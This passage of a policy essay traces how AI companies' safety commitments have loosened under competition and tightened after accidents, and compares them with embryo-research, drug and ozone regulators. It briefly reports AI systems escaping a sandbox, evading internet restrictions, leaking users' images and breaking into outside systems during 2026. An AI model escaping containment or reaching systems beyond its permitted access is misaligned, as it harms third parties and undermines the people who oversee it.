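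The promise of public acknowledgement is useful because outsiders might otherwise miss a loosening. The last two conditions are weaker than they look. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 60% and still be more protective than the rival, while letting through 40 times as many dangerous requests as before. It could also argue that overall risk had barely risen, since attackers could already use the rival's model. If every other company reasoned the same way, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them.

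### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a promise to stop if safety fell behind, regardless of what competitors did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

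Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced an earlier limit with a promise to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. The obligation ends once "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
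- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

The most likely situation is instead a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive, and the policy doesn't require any delay in that case. Even careful competitors might not satisfy the second condition. If each of four had an 80% chance of providing strong evidence, all four would do so only about 41% of the time (0.8^4).

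Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous: its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Government action had been slow. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company, since RAND had called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, though it said this had not happened yet. The company gave Business Insider a shorter explanation, "heightened competition" (quoted in Firstpost).

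According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

Anthropic has a decent defence. It considered keeping the old pledge and defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but rejected the idea, which would have left a limit in name only. It also now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve any report that relies heavily on comparisons with riskier rivals. It replaced some firm commitments with public goals, and it met one of them, on finding weaknesses in its own safeguards, almost three months early.

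Still, the change was drift under the definitions used here, because Anthropic had not learned that its models were less dangerous. It had learned that its pledge was burdensome and might achieve little alone. The pledge was also getting closer to taking effect when the company dropped it. Two weeks earlier, according to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy, the company had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

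Smaller changes in the same record attracted much less attention. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. The next version of the policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 the company first applied its stricter security standard, and that same month it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as an employee who knows how to steal a model. Other revisions tightened the policy, including one that added the threshold for AI research. Anthropic published eight versions in under three years, so anyone who read only the first and the latest would miss most of the changes.

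The new wording may already have had its first test. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. If the activated part was the threshold for automated research, version 3.0 calls for comprehensive logs of AI development, ambitious security projects and a report with outside review, but not a halt.

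### The pauses of 2026

By then, though, both companies had slowed down in ways that their written policies did not clearly require.

OpenAI was the first to act, pausing frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). That escape led to the breach of Hugging Face. The company also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework and added monitoring that requires about 20% more computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

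In September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* attributes the decision to several incidents. In one, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images. In others, agents gained unauthorised access to government websites. When Webtekno wrote in December, it was unclear whether the pause was still in force.

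OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives this as an example of holding a model back when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came at "a real competitive cost". That is probably true, but outsiders can't measure how much the company lost. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that month that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing, because it can use some of the freed chips to serve customers.

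Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Claude had recently broken into outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests, so the pause looks like another response to an accident. In November Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, which is harder to classify. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that this delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents". Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues, which suggests the delay was overdue.

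Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, though he recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. The company's wait was roughly a sixth to a quarter of that, which gives some indication of how much competition still restrained it.

Employees pushed the same way in the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for government help. Chief executives signed it too, so it was more than an employee revolt like the one at Google in 2018. A company that fears losing ground by slowing alone has good reason to ask for a rule that also binds its competitors.

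### Competition and accidents

| Date | Change | Direction | Trigger | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google lists applications it will not pursue | Tighter | Staff revolt | Google |
| June 2022 | Axon announces a Taser drone | Looser | School shooting | Axon, against its board's advice |
| June 2022 | Axon pauses the drone | Tighter | Nine resignations | Axon |
| February 2025 | Google removes its list | Looser | Stated: changing technology and international competition | Google |
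| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its clause on rivals | Looser, with conditions | Possible conduct of rivals | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Looser on pausing, tighter on reporting | Stated: competition, slow governments, safeguards too hard to meet alone | Anthropic |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses frontier training | Tighter | Sandbox escape | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | Tighter | Apparently, break-ins during tests | Anthropic |
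| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation | Tighter | Further incidents | OpenAI |
| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Tighter | Model not yet up to its safety standards | OpenAI |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next model | Tighter | None, according to Amodei | Anthropic |

In most cases since 2025, these companies loosened limits on AI when they were thinking about rivals and tightened them after accidents. Anthropic's November delay is an exception if Amodei's account is right. In March 2026 it was still reasonable to conclude that limits only loosen, but companies tightened some of them later that year.

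The link to accidents may be weaker than it looks. Serious incidents became public so often in the second half of 2026 that almost any pause would have followed one within weeks. The models were also becoming more capable, former researchers were warning publicly about the risks, and voters were paying attention. Any of these could have led to some of the same decisions.

Competition doesn't always loosen limits either. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which job candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a safety practice, and those companies then become interested in it. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023, and OpenAI published its proposal for limits on superintelligence a few hours after Amodei's essay. But Amodei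 concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the safety practices at the "top" of this race are still badly inadequate, so they don't justify the extra speed.

Most of the loosening since 2025 went into written policy, where it stays until someone reverses it, while most of the tightening consisted of pauses, which a company can end whenever it likes. If this continued, each accident would lead to a few months of caution, but the written rules would grow weaker with each revision. There are exceptions. OpenAI now cuts its frontier training systems off from the live internet, and its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning,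 the trial-and-error stage of training. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its trust the power to approve outside reviewers.

These findings rest on 11 decisions by four companies, too few to estimate frequencies. They are also the decisions that made news, and a company has much more reason to announce an expensive pause than to announce that staff now read an internal threshold more generously. Anthropic publishes marked-up versions of most revisions to its rules, which is part of why it appears to have loosened them more often than the others. The companies themselves are the main source for what triggered each decision, and a company might well prefer to say it chose to be careful than to say it had no choice.

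### What would carry over to a public body

A national body would somewhat weaken the argument about rivals, because it would bind every company in the country and none could say that a domestic competitor was moving faster. Companies could still point to foreign rivals. Google cited competition between democracies and other states in 2025, and Amodei still thinks a full pause would be wrong, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In an international body like MIRI's Research Controls division, member states would make the same argument about countries outside the coalition, and each would question the other members' honesty.

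Companies would also try to shape the public rule. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained in the autumn that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would override much state law and make it very hard for the government to block a model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports the complaint alongside Amodei's reply, which listed costly choices that included delaying a model and supporting California's AI safety law. The complaint and the reply are compatible, because a company can sincerely want regulation and still want a version that leaves most decisions to itself. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's November proposal would let limits on superintelligence rise as confidence in safety techniques grew, but left open who would enforce them.

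Accidents lead public bodies to restrict research too, as the 2014 pause in funding for some flu research showed. But governments usually take longer to act than OpenAI did, and the alarm may fade before they finish writing the rule.

The biggest difference is how visible the failures are. All the AI accidents of 2026 involved systems that companies had already built, and investigators could describe what those systems did and journalists could report it. A new training method doesn't act on its own, so if a restriction body wrongly allowed the protein group to publish its method, nothing alarming would happen that year. The harm might come much later, through a model that several other discoveries had also made possible. The kind of event that pushed AI companies towards caution would therefore seldom warn a research committee that its boundary had become too loose, while companies would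 keep asking it for permission.

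## Three regulators that held under pressure

Some regulators with vague mandates have resisted strong pressure. Britain has kept the same limit on embryo research since 1990. The FDA kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market in the early 1960s. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, an expert panel reviewed exemptions for a banned pesticide while those exemptions fell from 16,000 tonnes a year to zero. These are probably among the best counterexamples to the argument that restriction bodies fail, although saying no meant giving up less in each case than it would in AI.

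### Choosing fourteen days

In July 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the British government asked a committee to recommend "policies and safeguards" for research and treatment involving human embryos. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired it, and its other 15 members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and one specialist in mammalian development. The government did not tell the committee whether embryo research should be legal, or how old an embryo could be before scientists had to stop.

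In the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), the committee members declined to say when a person's life begins because they thought the question mixed facts with moral judgements. They asked instead how people ought to treat an embryo. They found no natural stopping point in biology, because development is continuous and each stage depends on the last. But they wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety, and the organisations that gave evidence had suggested several.

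| Proposed limit | Days after fertilisation | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo begins to attach to the womb | About 6 | Some of the groups that gave evidence |
| Embryo has finished attaching | 11 to 13 | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| Fixed number of days | 14 | British Medical Association |
| Nervous system begins to develop | 17 | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
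| Neural tube begins to close | 22 to 23, minus a few days for safety | People who thought only the capacity for pain mattered |

The committee chose 14 days. A ridge of cells called the primitive streak appears at around day 15, the last stage at which an embryo can split into identical twins. Before then it is hard to call the embryo one individual, since it might still become two. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) traces the decision to a meeting on 9 November 1983.

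A limit of 13 or 16 days would have been about as easy to defend as 14. Any such number has a big advantage, because an inspector can check it from laboratory records without guessing what the research might lead to. The limit also covered techniques that nobody had invented yet. Some people feared that scientists would one day grow a baby entirely outside the body, and the committee could point out that the limit already ruled this out.

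The members never agreed about the underlying ethics. Three opposed all research on embryos. Four more would have allowed research on embryos left over from IVF, but not the creation of embryos for research. So nine of the 16 members supported the most permissive recommendation. Even so, the members who accepted some research agreed that Parliament, not a licensing body, should decide whether to allow the creation of embryos for research.

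### A licence, a crime and a lay majority

The committee had no power to restrict anything, and for several years it looked as if Parliament might ban the research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban it, but opponents blocked the bill by using up the time for debate. Scientists set up a voluntary licensing body that year, partly to show that they could regulate themselves. By April 1990 opinion had shifted, and the Commons voted 364 to 193 to let research continue.

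The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. The penalty is up to two years in prison, or up to ten for keeping an embryo past 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak. The Act also created a licensing body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Its chair and deputy chair may not be doctors or embryo researchers, and those professions must make up fewer than half of the other members.

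The lay majority probably helped the public trust the HFEA, but it can't explain why the fourteen-day limit held. The HFEA has no power to license research past day 14, so a scientist who wanted to go further had no reason to lobby its members. The members use their discretion on narrower questions, such as whether a project needs human embryos. Warnock's committee had also recommended that the licensing body have no role in funding research, so its members wouldn't have to judge projects they had paid for.

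The fourteen-day limit alone would have had much less effect. According to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*, an American government report proposed the same limit in 1979, five years before Warnock's committee did. The United States never wrote it into law, though scientists there still use it as a guide.

### Cloned embryos in the House of Lords

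The 1990 Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". In 1996 scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an unfertilised egg whose own nucleus they had removed. Warnock's committee had discussed swapping nuclei, but it imagined scientists starting with a fertilised egg. The Act banned replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, so the ban did not cover the method used to make Dolly.

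The ProLife Alliance, a party that opposed embryo research, argued in court that cloned human embryos therefore fell outside the Act. A High Court judge agreed in November 2001. Within weeks, Parliament banned placing a cloned embryo in a woman, but research on such embryos seemed unregulated until the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling. In 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously held that the Act did apply. The judges reasoned that Parliament had wanted to control all live human embryos outside the body, and that the drafters had mentioned fertilisation because they knew of no other way to make an embryo.

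Abraham Sofaer had made a similar argument about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when he claimed that its definition covered only the technology of 1972. The Lords rejected that kind of reading and applied an existing definition to a new technique. But AI drafters shouldn't count on judges to fix their definitions, because the High Court judge had read the same words as excluding the technique.

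### After the limit began to bind

For most of its history, the fourteen-day limit didn't stop any research. HFEA's discussion paper *The regulation of scientific developments part 2* (2022) calls the original limit "in one sense theoretical" because researchers couldn't keep embryos alive that long. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* says the practical maximum was seven days until 2016, when teams in Britain and the United States reached 12 or 13 days and could have continued.

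Pressure to relax the limit then grew. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, had told scientists to stop at 14 days. In 2021 it removed longer experiments from its list of prohibited work. Bristows' *Human embryo research* says the revised guidelines recommended meaningful public engagement to inform any change in regulation. The new guidelines didn't change what British laboratories could do, because the society can't amend an Act of Parliament.

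The British regulator, the HFEA, now wants a longer limit too. According to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, it proposed letting researchers apply, case by case, to keep embryos for up to 28 days. It had found evidence that the public would support an extension if regulation was robust. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, prepared a briefing for a debate on the law in June 2026. The briefing describes researchers destroying embryos at 14 days purely for legal reasons and refers to an "erosion of the UK's competitive edge". Google also cited competition when it dropped its list of forbidden AI applications.

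The HFEA is proposing a different balance between moral unease and medical benefit, which is not quite a revision in the sense used here. Scientists have learned a lot about what they could do with a 20-day embryo, but nothing that settles how people ought to treat one. The HFEA has left that choice to Parliament, which seems right. If Parliament agrees, the HFEA will have to decide which projects should get the extra two weeks, and researchers will have much more reason to lobby it.

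Scientists can also make embryo models, clusters of stem cells that develop somewhat like embryos. *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo* lists them as one of three subjects the HFEA has been examining, and the current proposals include bringing them under the law. A fourteen-day count would not work well for a model, because it has no fertilisation to count from and could reach a given stage faster than an embryo. Parliament would have to choose a stage of development or some other limit.

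### Thalidomide and the sixty-day clock

Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor, had been at the FDA for a month when the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. The drug was already available in about two dozen countries, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that Kelsey recalled being given the application because she was new and her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

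The 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe but did little to define "safe". UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* adds that there were no formal requirements for the data companies had to submit. If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. The law therefore permitted new drugs by default, even though its purpose was to protect patients.

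Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* says that Kelsey could refuse the application only by proving the drug unsafe, and that she had no data to do so. In fact, the law also let the FDA refuse a drug if the company's tests were inadequate. But a formal refusal gave the company the right to a hearing, which it might win.

Kelsey found a simpler way to hold the application back, which was to tell Merrell that it was incomplete. The company then had to supply more evidence, and the 60 days began again. WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) reports that this happened several times. She could keep the drug off the market without proving it was dangerous, as long as she kept finding real gaps in the evidence.

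Kelsey thought Merrell's thalidomide application was "just too positive", and her colleagues found weaknesses in the data on how the body absorbed the drug. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking thalidomide for months. She asked Merrell what it knew about the nerve damage, and later asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

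Merrell's staff telephoned, visited and complained to Kelsey's superiors, contacting the agency about 50 times in all. The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* describes "constant pressure from the company". According to Warsh (2018), Merrell had five tons of thalidomide in American warehouses, ready to sell. In November 1961 a German doctor linked the drug to birth defects, and its German maker withdrew it. Merrell gave up its application the following March. Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children worldwide.

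About 14 months passed between the application and the German withdrawal, enough time for seven 60-day periods. If a reviewer had an 80% chance of holding firm in each period, the chance of doing so in all seven would have been about 21% (0.8^7). If the law had required the FDA's consent, the same reviewer could have hesitated, been away or lost an argument without letting the drug through.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter emphasizes that Kelsey belonged to a team that applied new professional standards. Warsh cites him to correct popular accounts, which often make this a story about one brave official. Kelsey's superiors also backed her, or at least didn't overrule her. An AI restriction body could train a team like hers, but it couldn't rely on recruiting someone like Kelsey.

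She was also lucky. In the autumn of 1960 neither she nor Merrell knew about the birth defects, and the nerve damage alone might have led only to a warning on the label. Asking for more evidence was right given what she knew, but it mattered far more than she could have predicted.

The FDA's refusal also didn't stop Merrell from giving thalidomide to doctors for testing, which didn't require approval. The company supplied more than 1,000 American doctors, who gave the drug to about 20,000 patients, and few of the doctors kept proper records. At least 17 American children had thalidomide injuries, some from tablets their mothers had obtained abroad.

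### What Congress changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying to pass a drug bill, mainly in response to high drug prices. The bill was at risk of failing until newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed a strengthened version that October with no votes against it.

The new law reversed the default: a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA had approved it. Companies also had to show that a drug worked, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". They had to give the FDA information about planned trials, and doctors generally had to get their patients' consent. Kelsey's successors could reject a weak application openly, without restarting the review period.

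The 1962 law also clarified the agency's mandate, because "adequate and well-controlled" describes features of an experiment that a statistician can check. Two reviewers may disagree about how much risk a safe sleeping pill can carry, but they should usually agree about whether a trial had a control group. Officials still had to weigh benefits against risks, but they had much better evidence.

### Aducanumab

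The same agency did much worse in 2021, despite having a better law and far more staff. In 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's treatment, because an early analysis suggested they would fail. The company later reported that patients on the higher dose in one trial had declined slightly more slowly, but the other trial showed no benefit.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether it could treat the trial with better results as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The FDA still granted the drug accelerated approval in June 2021. This route lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug changes a biological marker and that change is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab removed amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain that many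 scientists think contribute to Alzheimer's.

The agency had not asked its advisers about that justification, and three of them resigned. A congressional investigation reported in 2022 that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen, including on a joint briefing document for the advisers' meeting. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely limited coverage of the drug to patients in trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

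The FDA had reasons for its decision. People with Alzheimer's have few options, many patients and their families wanted the drug, and Congress had endorsed accepting weaker evidence for serious diseases. Another drug that removes amyloid plaques later modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial, so the marker may have been a reasonable choice. But the FDA adopted it only after its advisers had found the direct evidence unconvincing. A rule about naming evidence in advance would prevent that kind of switch.

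The advisers held firm here, but the agency's officials overruled them. Pham-Kanter's study of drug votes examined a different risk, that financial ties might sway advisers. The law still required well-controlled trials, but Congress and the FDA had added a more vaguely worded exception that a company with a weak application could use. This fits what Mahoney and Thelen call layering.

### The Montreal Protocol's experts

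Governments that joined the Montreal Protocol agreed on fixed dates to stop making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but they allowed exemptions. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and its specialist committees review exemption requests and make recommendations, and the member governments decide.

Many of the experts work for companies that the treaty affects. UNEP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) lists members from the air-conditioning maker Trane, the chemical company Chemours and the drug companies GlaxoSmithKline and AstraZeneca, and from universities, hospitals and governments. Members serve terms of up to four years, which governments or committee chairs can renew, and they publish their interests.

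A body like this can restrain industry partly because the companies want different things. A company that has invested in a substitute gains when the old chemical disappears, so its expert has a reason to challenge a rival who claims that no substitute works. This makes the group less one-sided than a committee of researchers from the leading AI companies would be.

The panel also had better definitions than many bodies do. In 1992 governments agreed that a use was "essential" only if it was necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and if no feasible alternative was acceptable for health and the environment. In 1993, on the panel's advice, they refused to allow any new production of halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, for 1994, because they judged that substitutes and recycled stocks were enough. The committee that oversaw smallpox research also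 had to judge what was "essential," but it had no comparable test.

### Methyl bromide and "critical" uses

The harder fight was over methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil. Developed countries had to stop most uses by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, except those that qualified as "critical". UNEP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2024) reproduces the criteria for critical uses.

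- Losing the chemical would cause a "significant market disruption".
- No technically and economically feasible alternative is available to the user.
- The user is taking all feasible steps to reduce use and emissions.
- Existing stocks are not sufficient.
- The country is making an appropriate effort to find and introduce substitutes.

The panel judges all of these except market disruption, which the government requesting the exemption determines for itself. This division was sensible because agricultural scientists can compare crop yields but have no special authority over how much disruption is too much. It also let the government, which had the strongest interest in a generous reading, interpret the vaguest phrase.

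The United States asked for 10,754 tonnes for 2005, more than all the other developed countries combined. American growers applied to the Environmental Protection Agency, which reviewed their requests before the government sent them on, and each round could take up to three years, according to the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. Down To Earth (2004) reports that developed countries won their extensions by arguing that no substitute was economically viable.

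| Year | Tonnes requested by developed countries | Tonnes approved | Share approved | US share of tonnes approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 86% | 60% |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 84% | 77% |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 80% | 88% |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 100% | 91% |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 92% | 0% |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 100% | 0% |

Approved use fell by more than 99%, but the approval rate hardly changed at first and later rose. Between 2005 and 2013, governments approved about 86% of the tonnage that developed countries asked for, so most of the decline came from countries asking for less each year. The reviews may still have helped, since a government that expects experts to check its figures will probably ask for less. The criteria also required countries to keep working on substitutes, which made each later request harder to justify.

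The early exemptions look generous. American companies held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2004, more than the American exemption for the following year, even though one criterion for an exemption was that existing stocks were insufficient. UNEP's panel points out that private owners might not sell their stocks to the farmers who need them, and that rules can prevent transfers. That is a fair explanation for some of the new production, but probably not all of it. Developed countries received exemptions for about 60,000 tonnes after their own deadline.

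The last exemption was for a strawberry nursery in Canada. In UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8*, governments allowed it 2.85 tonnes for 2025 and said that all parties "should strive to respect" the panel's work. Canada committed not to ask again, and nobody submitted a request in 2026.

Another exemption has no such reviews. Countries may use as much methyl bromide as they like to treat goods for quarantine and before shipment, and they produced 8,935 tonnes for this in 2024. The panel thinks good alternatives exist for many pre-shipment treatments, but it can only suggest limits to governments. The amount of methyl bromide in the atmosphere has stopped falling. The panel says tighter rules on these treatments could cut emissions by about as much as the phase-out of critical uses did.

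A halon shortage may soon test the definition of "essential" again. Aircraft still rely on recycled halon for some fire extinguishers, and the panel expects supplies to run out around 2035, give or take four years. If no substitute is ready, governments will have to choose between allowing new production of a banned chemical and grounding aircraft. That choice would put the panel under far more pressure than strawberry growers could.

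### Other explanations for their success

These regulators held in large part because their refusals deprived people of little. Warnock's committee set a limit that no laboratory could reach for more than 30 years. Americans already had other sleeping pills, so patients lost very little from Kelsey's delay, though Merrell lost a great deal. Farmers could increasingly use other fumigants or grow plants without soil. By contrast, an AI company that had to give up a method that cuts training costs by 40% would lose money immediately and couldn't buy a harmless substitute.

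Substitutes are only part of the explanation, though. The European Union obtained exemptions for 4,393 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2005 and asked for none from 2009. The United States kept its exemptions until 2016. Their soils and crops differ, but both had access to much of the same research, so their governments' willingness to use the alternatives must have mattered too. Merrell's campaign also shows that an applicant may fight just as hard when refusal does the public almost no harm.

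A second explanation is that politicians had already made the hardest decision. This fits Britain, where Parliament fixed the fourteen-day limit, and largely fits the Montreal Protocol, where governments fixed the deadlines and left experts to assess exceptions. It doesn't fit the FDA, because Congress gave the agency a vague word and a default that favoured the company. Thalidomide, the case that depended most on particular people, is therefore the only one of the three in which a body with wide discretion and little legal support upheld the main limit itself.

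The biggest problem may be selection, because people remember these regulators for their successes. Suppose an agency has a one-in-four chance of stopping each dangerous drug and reviews eight of them. It will stop at least one about 90% of the time (1 − 0.75^8), and historians will write about that one even though the agency let most of the others through.

The FDA's record in those years supports this suspicion. In 1960, under the same law, it approved another Merrell drug, a cholesterol treatment called MER/29. Merrell withdrew it in 1962 after patients developed cataracts, and investigators found that the company had falsified its animal data. Demanding more evidence is a weaker defence when the applicant is willing to falsify it. So thalidomide shows that a regulator with a vague mandate can hold, but it is little evidence of how often that happens.

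The other two cases are less subject to selection bias, because they consist of many decisions over decades. But they were still chosen from among all regulators, including the ones described earlier that gave way.

### Features in common

| Feature | British embryo research | FDA and thalidomide | Montreal Protocol panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants had to supply the evidence | Yes | Yes, because Kelsey kept asking | Yes |
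| Reviewers could understand and challenge it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal cost the public little | Until about 2016 | Yes | More so as substitutes spread |
| Work stayed forbidden if nobody acted | Yes | No, until 1962 | Yes |
| Politicians fixed the main line | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unlicensed work was a crime | Yes | Selling was, but testing needed no approval | Left to national law |
| Lay people formed a majority | Yes | No | No |
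| Some companies gained from the ban | No | No | Yes |

All three regulators share the first three features. In each case, the applicant had to produce evidence, the reviewers didn't have to prove that the work would cause harm, and they knew enough to see what was missing. Kelsey could ask for data on nerve damage, the methyl bromide committee could ask why a method that worked in Spain wouldn't work in Florida, and the HFEA could ask why mouse embryos wouldn't suffice.

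An AI restriction body could copy this fairly easily. A company that wanted to use a new training method would have to show that the method did not significantly speed up progress towards superintelligence, and would have to wait while reviewers asked for more tests. The body would need enough expertise to recognise a weak answer, so the shortage of independent specialists described earlier could be a more serious obstacle than the wording of its mandate.

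Only Britain's regulator had a lay majority, and only the Montreal Protocol had companies that profited from the restriction by selling substitutes. Since the other regulators managed without these features, neither seems necessary, though either might help. In AI, it is hard to see which companies would profit from a ban on general capabilities research. Those that sell narrow systems for medicine or engineering might gain customers, but many of them currently build on the leading companies' models.

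The low stakes of refusal are harder to copy, because they depend largely on timing. Warnock's committee could set its limit calmly in 1984 because no laboratory was waiting to run an experiment that the limit would prohibit. Legislators who now banned AI systems from developing their successors without human involvement would still have some of that advantage, since no company has disclosed a system that can do it. They would have much less if they waited until several companies depended on the practice, because the restriction body would then face something closer to the American request for methyl bromide.

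## Rules for changing the boundary

Britain's fourteen-day limit on embryo research lasted partly because the regulator had no power to change it. A restriction body that can change its own boundary will hear similar requests to move it year after year, and a single bad decision may let dangerous work through.

If a committee reviews its boundary once a year, and each review has a probability p of producing an unjustified and permanent loosening, the chance that the boundary is intact after n reviews is (1 − p)^n. If p is 10%, that chance drops below half in the seventh year and is about 12% after 20 years. Requiring a second body to agree to each change can reduce the risk a lot if the two bodies rarely make the same mistake.

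| Who must agree to a loosening | Chance of a bad loosening each year | Chance the boundary lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 10% | 12% |
| Two fully independent bodies | 1% | 82% |
| Two bodies, where the second agrees 70% of the time when the first does | 7% | 23% |

The third row is probably more realistic than the second, because two panels whose members trained in the same laboratories and read the same company data would tend to make the same mistakes.

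The model simplifies a lot, and some of its assumptions are too gloomy while others are too hopeful.

- Bodies differ. If half of them have a p of 2% and half have 18%, the average is still 10%, but about 34% of boundaries last 20 years. Nearly all of those belong to the stronger bodies, so a body that has held for a decade deserves more trust than a new one.
- Requests can arrive more than once a year. A body that hears 50 requests a year and wrongly grants one in a hundred has about a 39% chance of making at least one bad decision each year.
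- A body can restore an old rule, but it can't withdraw a method that someone published in the meantime.
- The formula counts only decisions, so it misses a boundary that loosens because nobody updates it.
- A body that refused everything would get a perfect score, even if good evidence supported some of the requests.

### Thirty days and two vetoes

Article III of MIRI's draft agreement sets the rules for changing the research categories in Article VIII. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. It can act on its own initiative only by consensus, and either member can veto a decision by the Technical Body. The November 2025 text still seems to be current. The conference version that Scher and colleagues published in July 2026 omits the articles and refers readers to the full paper, and MIRI's summary from May describes the same vetoes and thirty-day rule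 for emergency changes.

Suppose researchers find a promising way to train capable models on gaming computers. Scher and colleagues say the categories may later need to cover research on consumer hardware. Tightening the boundary to include it would work as follows.

1. The Director-General, who heads the Technical Body, decides that inaction poses a security risk and prohibits the research immediately.
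2. Member states have to prevent the research for thirty days.
3. The prohibition then lapses unless the United States and China have both approved it.

Either country can therefore end the prohibition by doing nothing. The draft doesn't specify whether the Director-General could reissue the order on day 31, or whether a country could use its general veto before the thirty days end.

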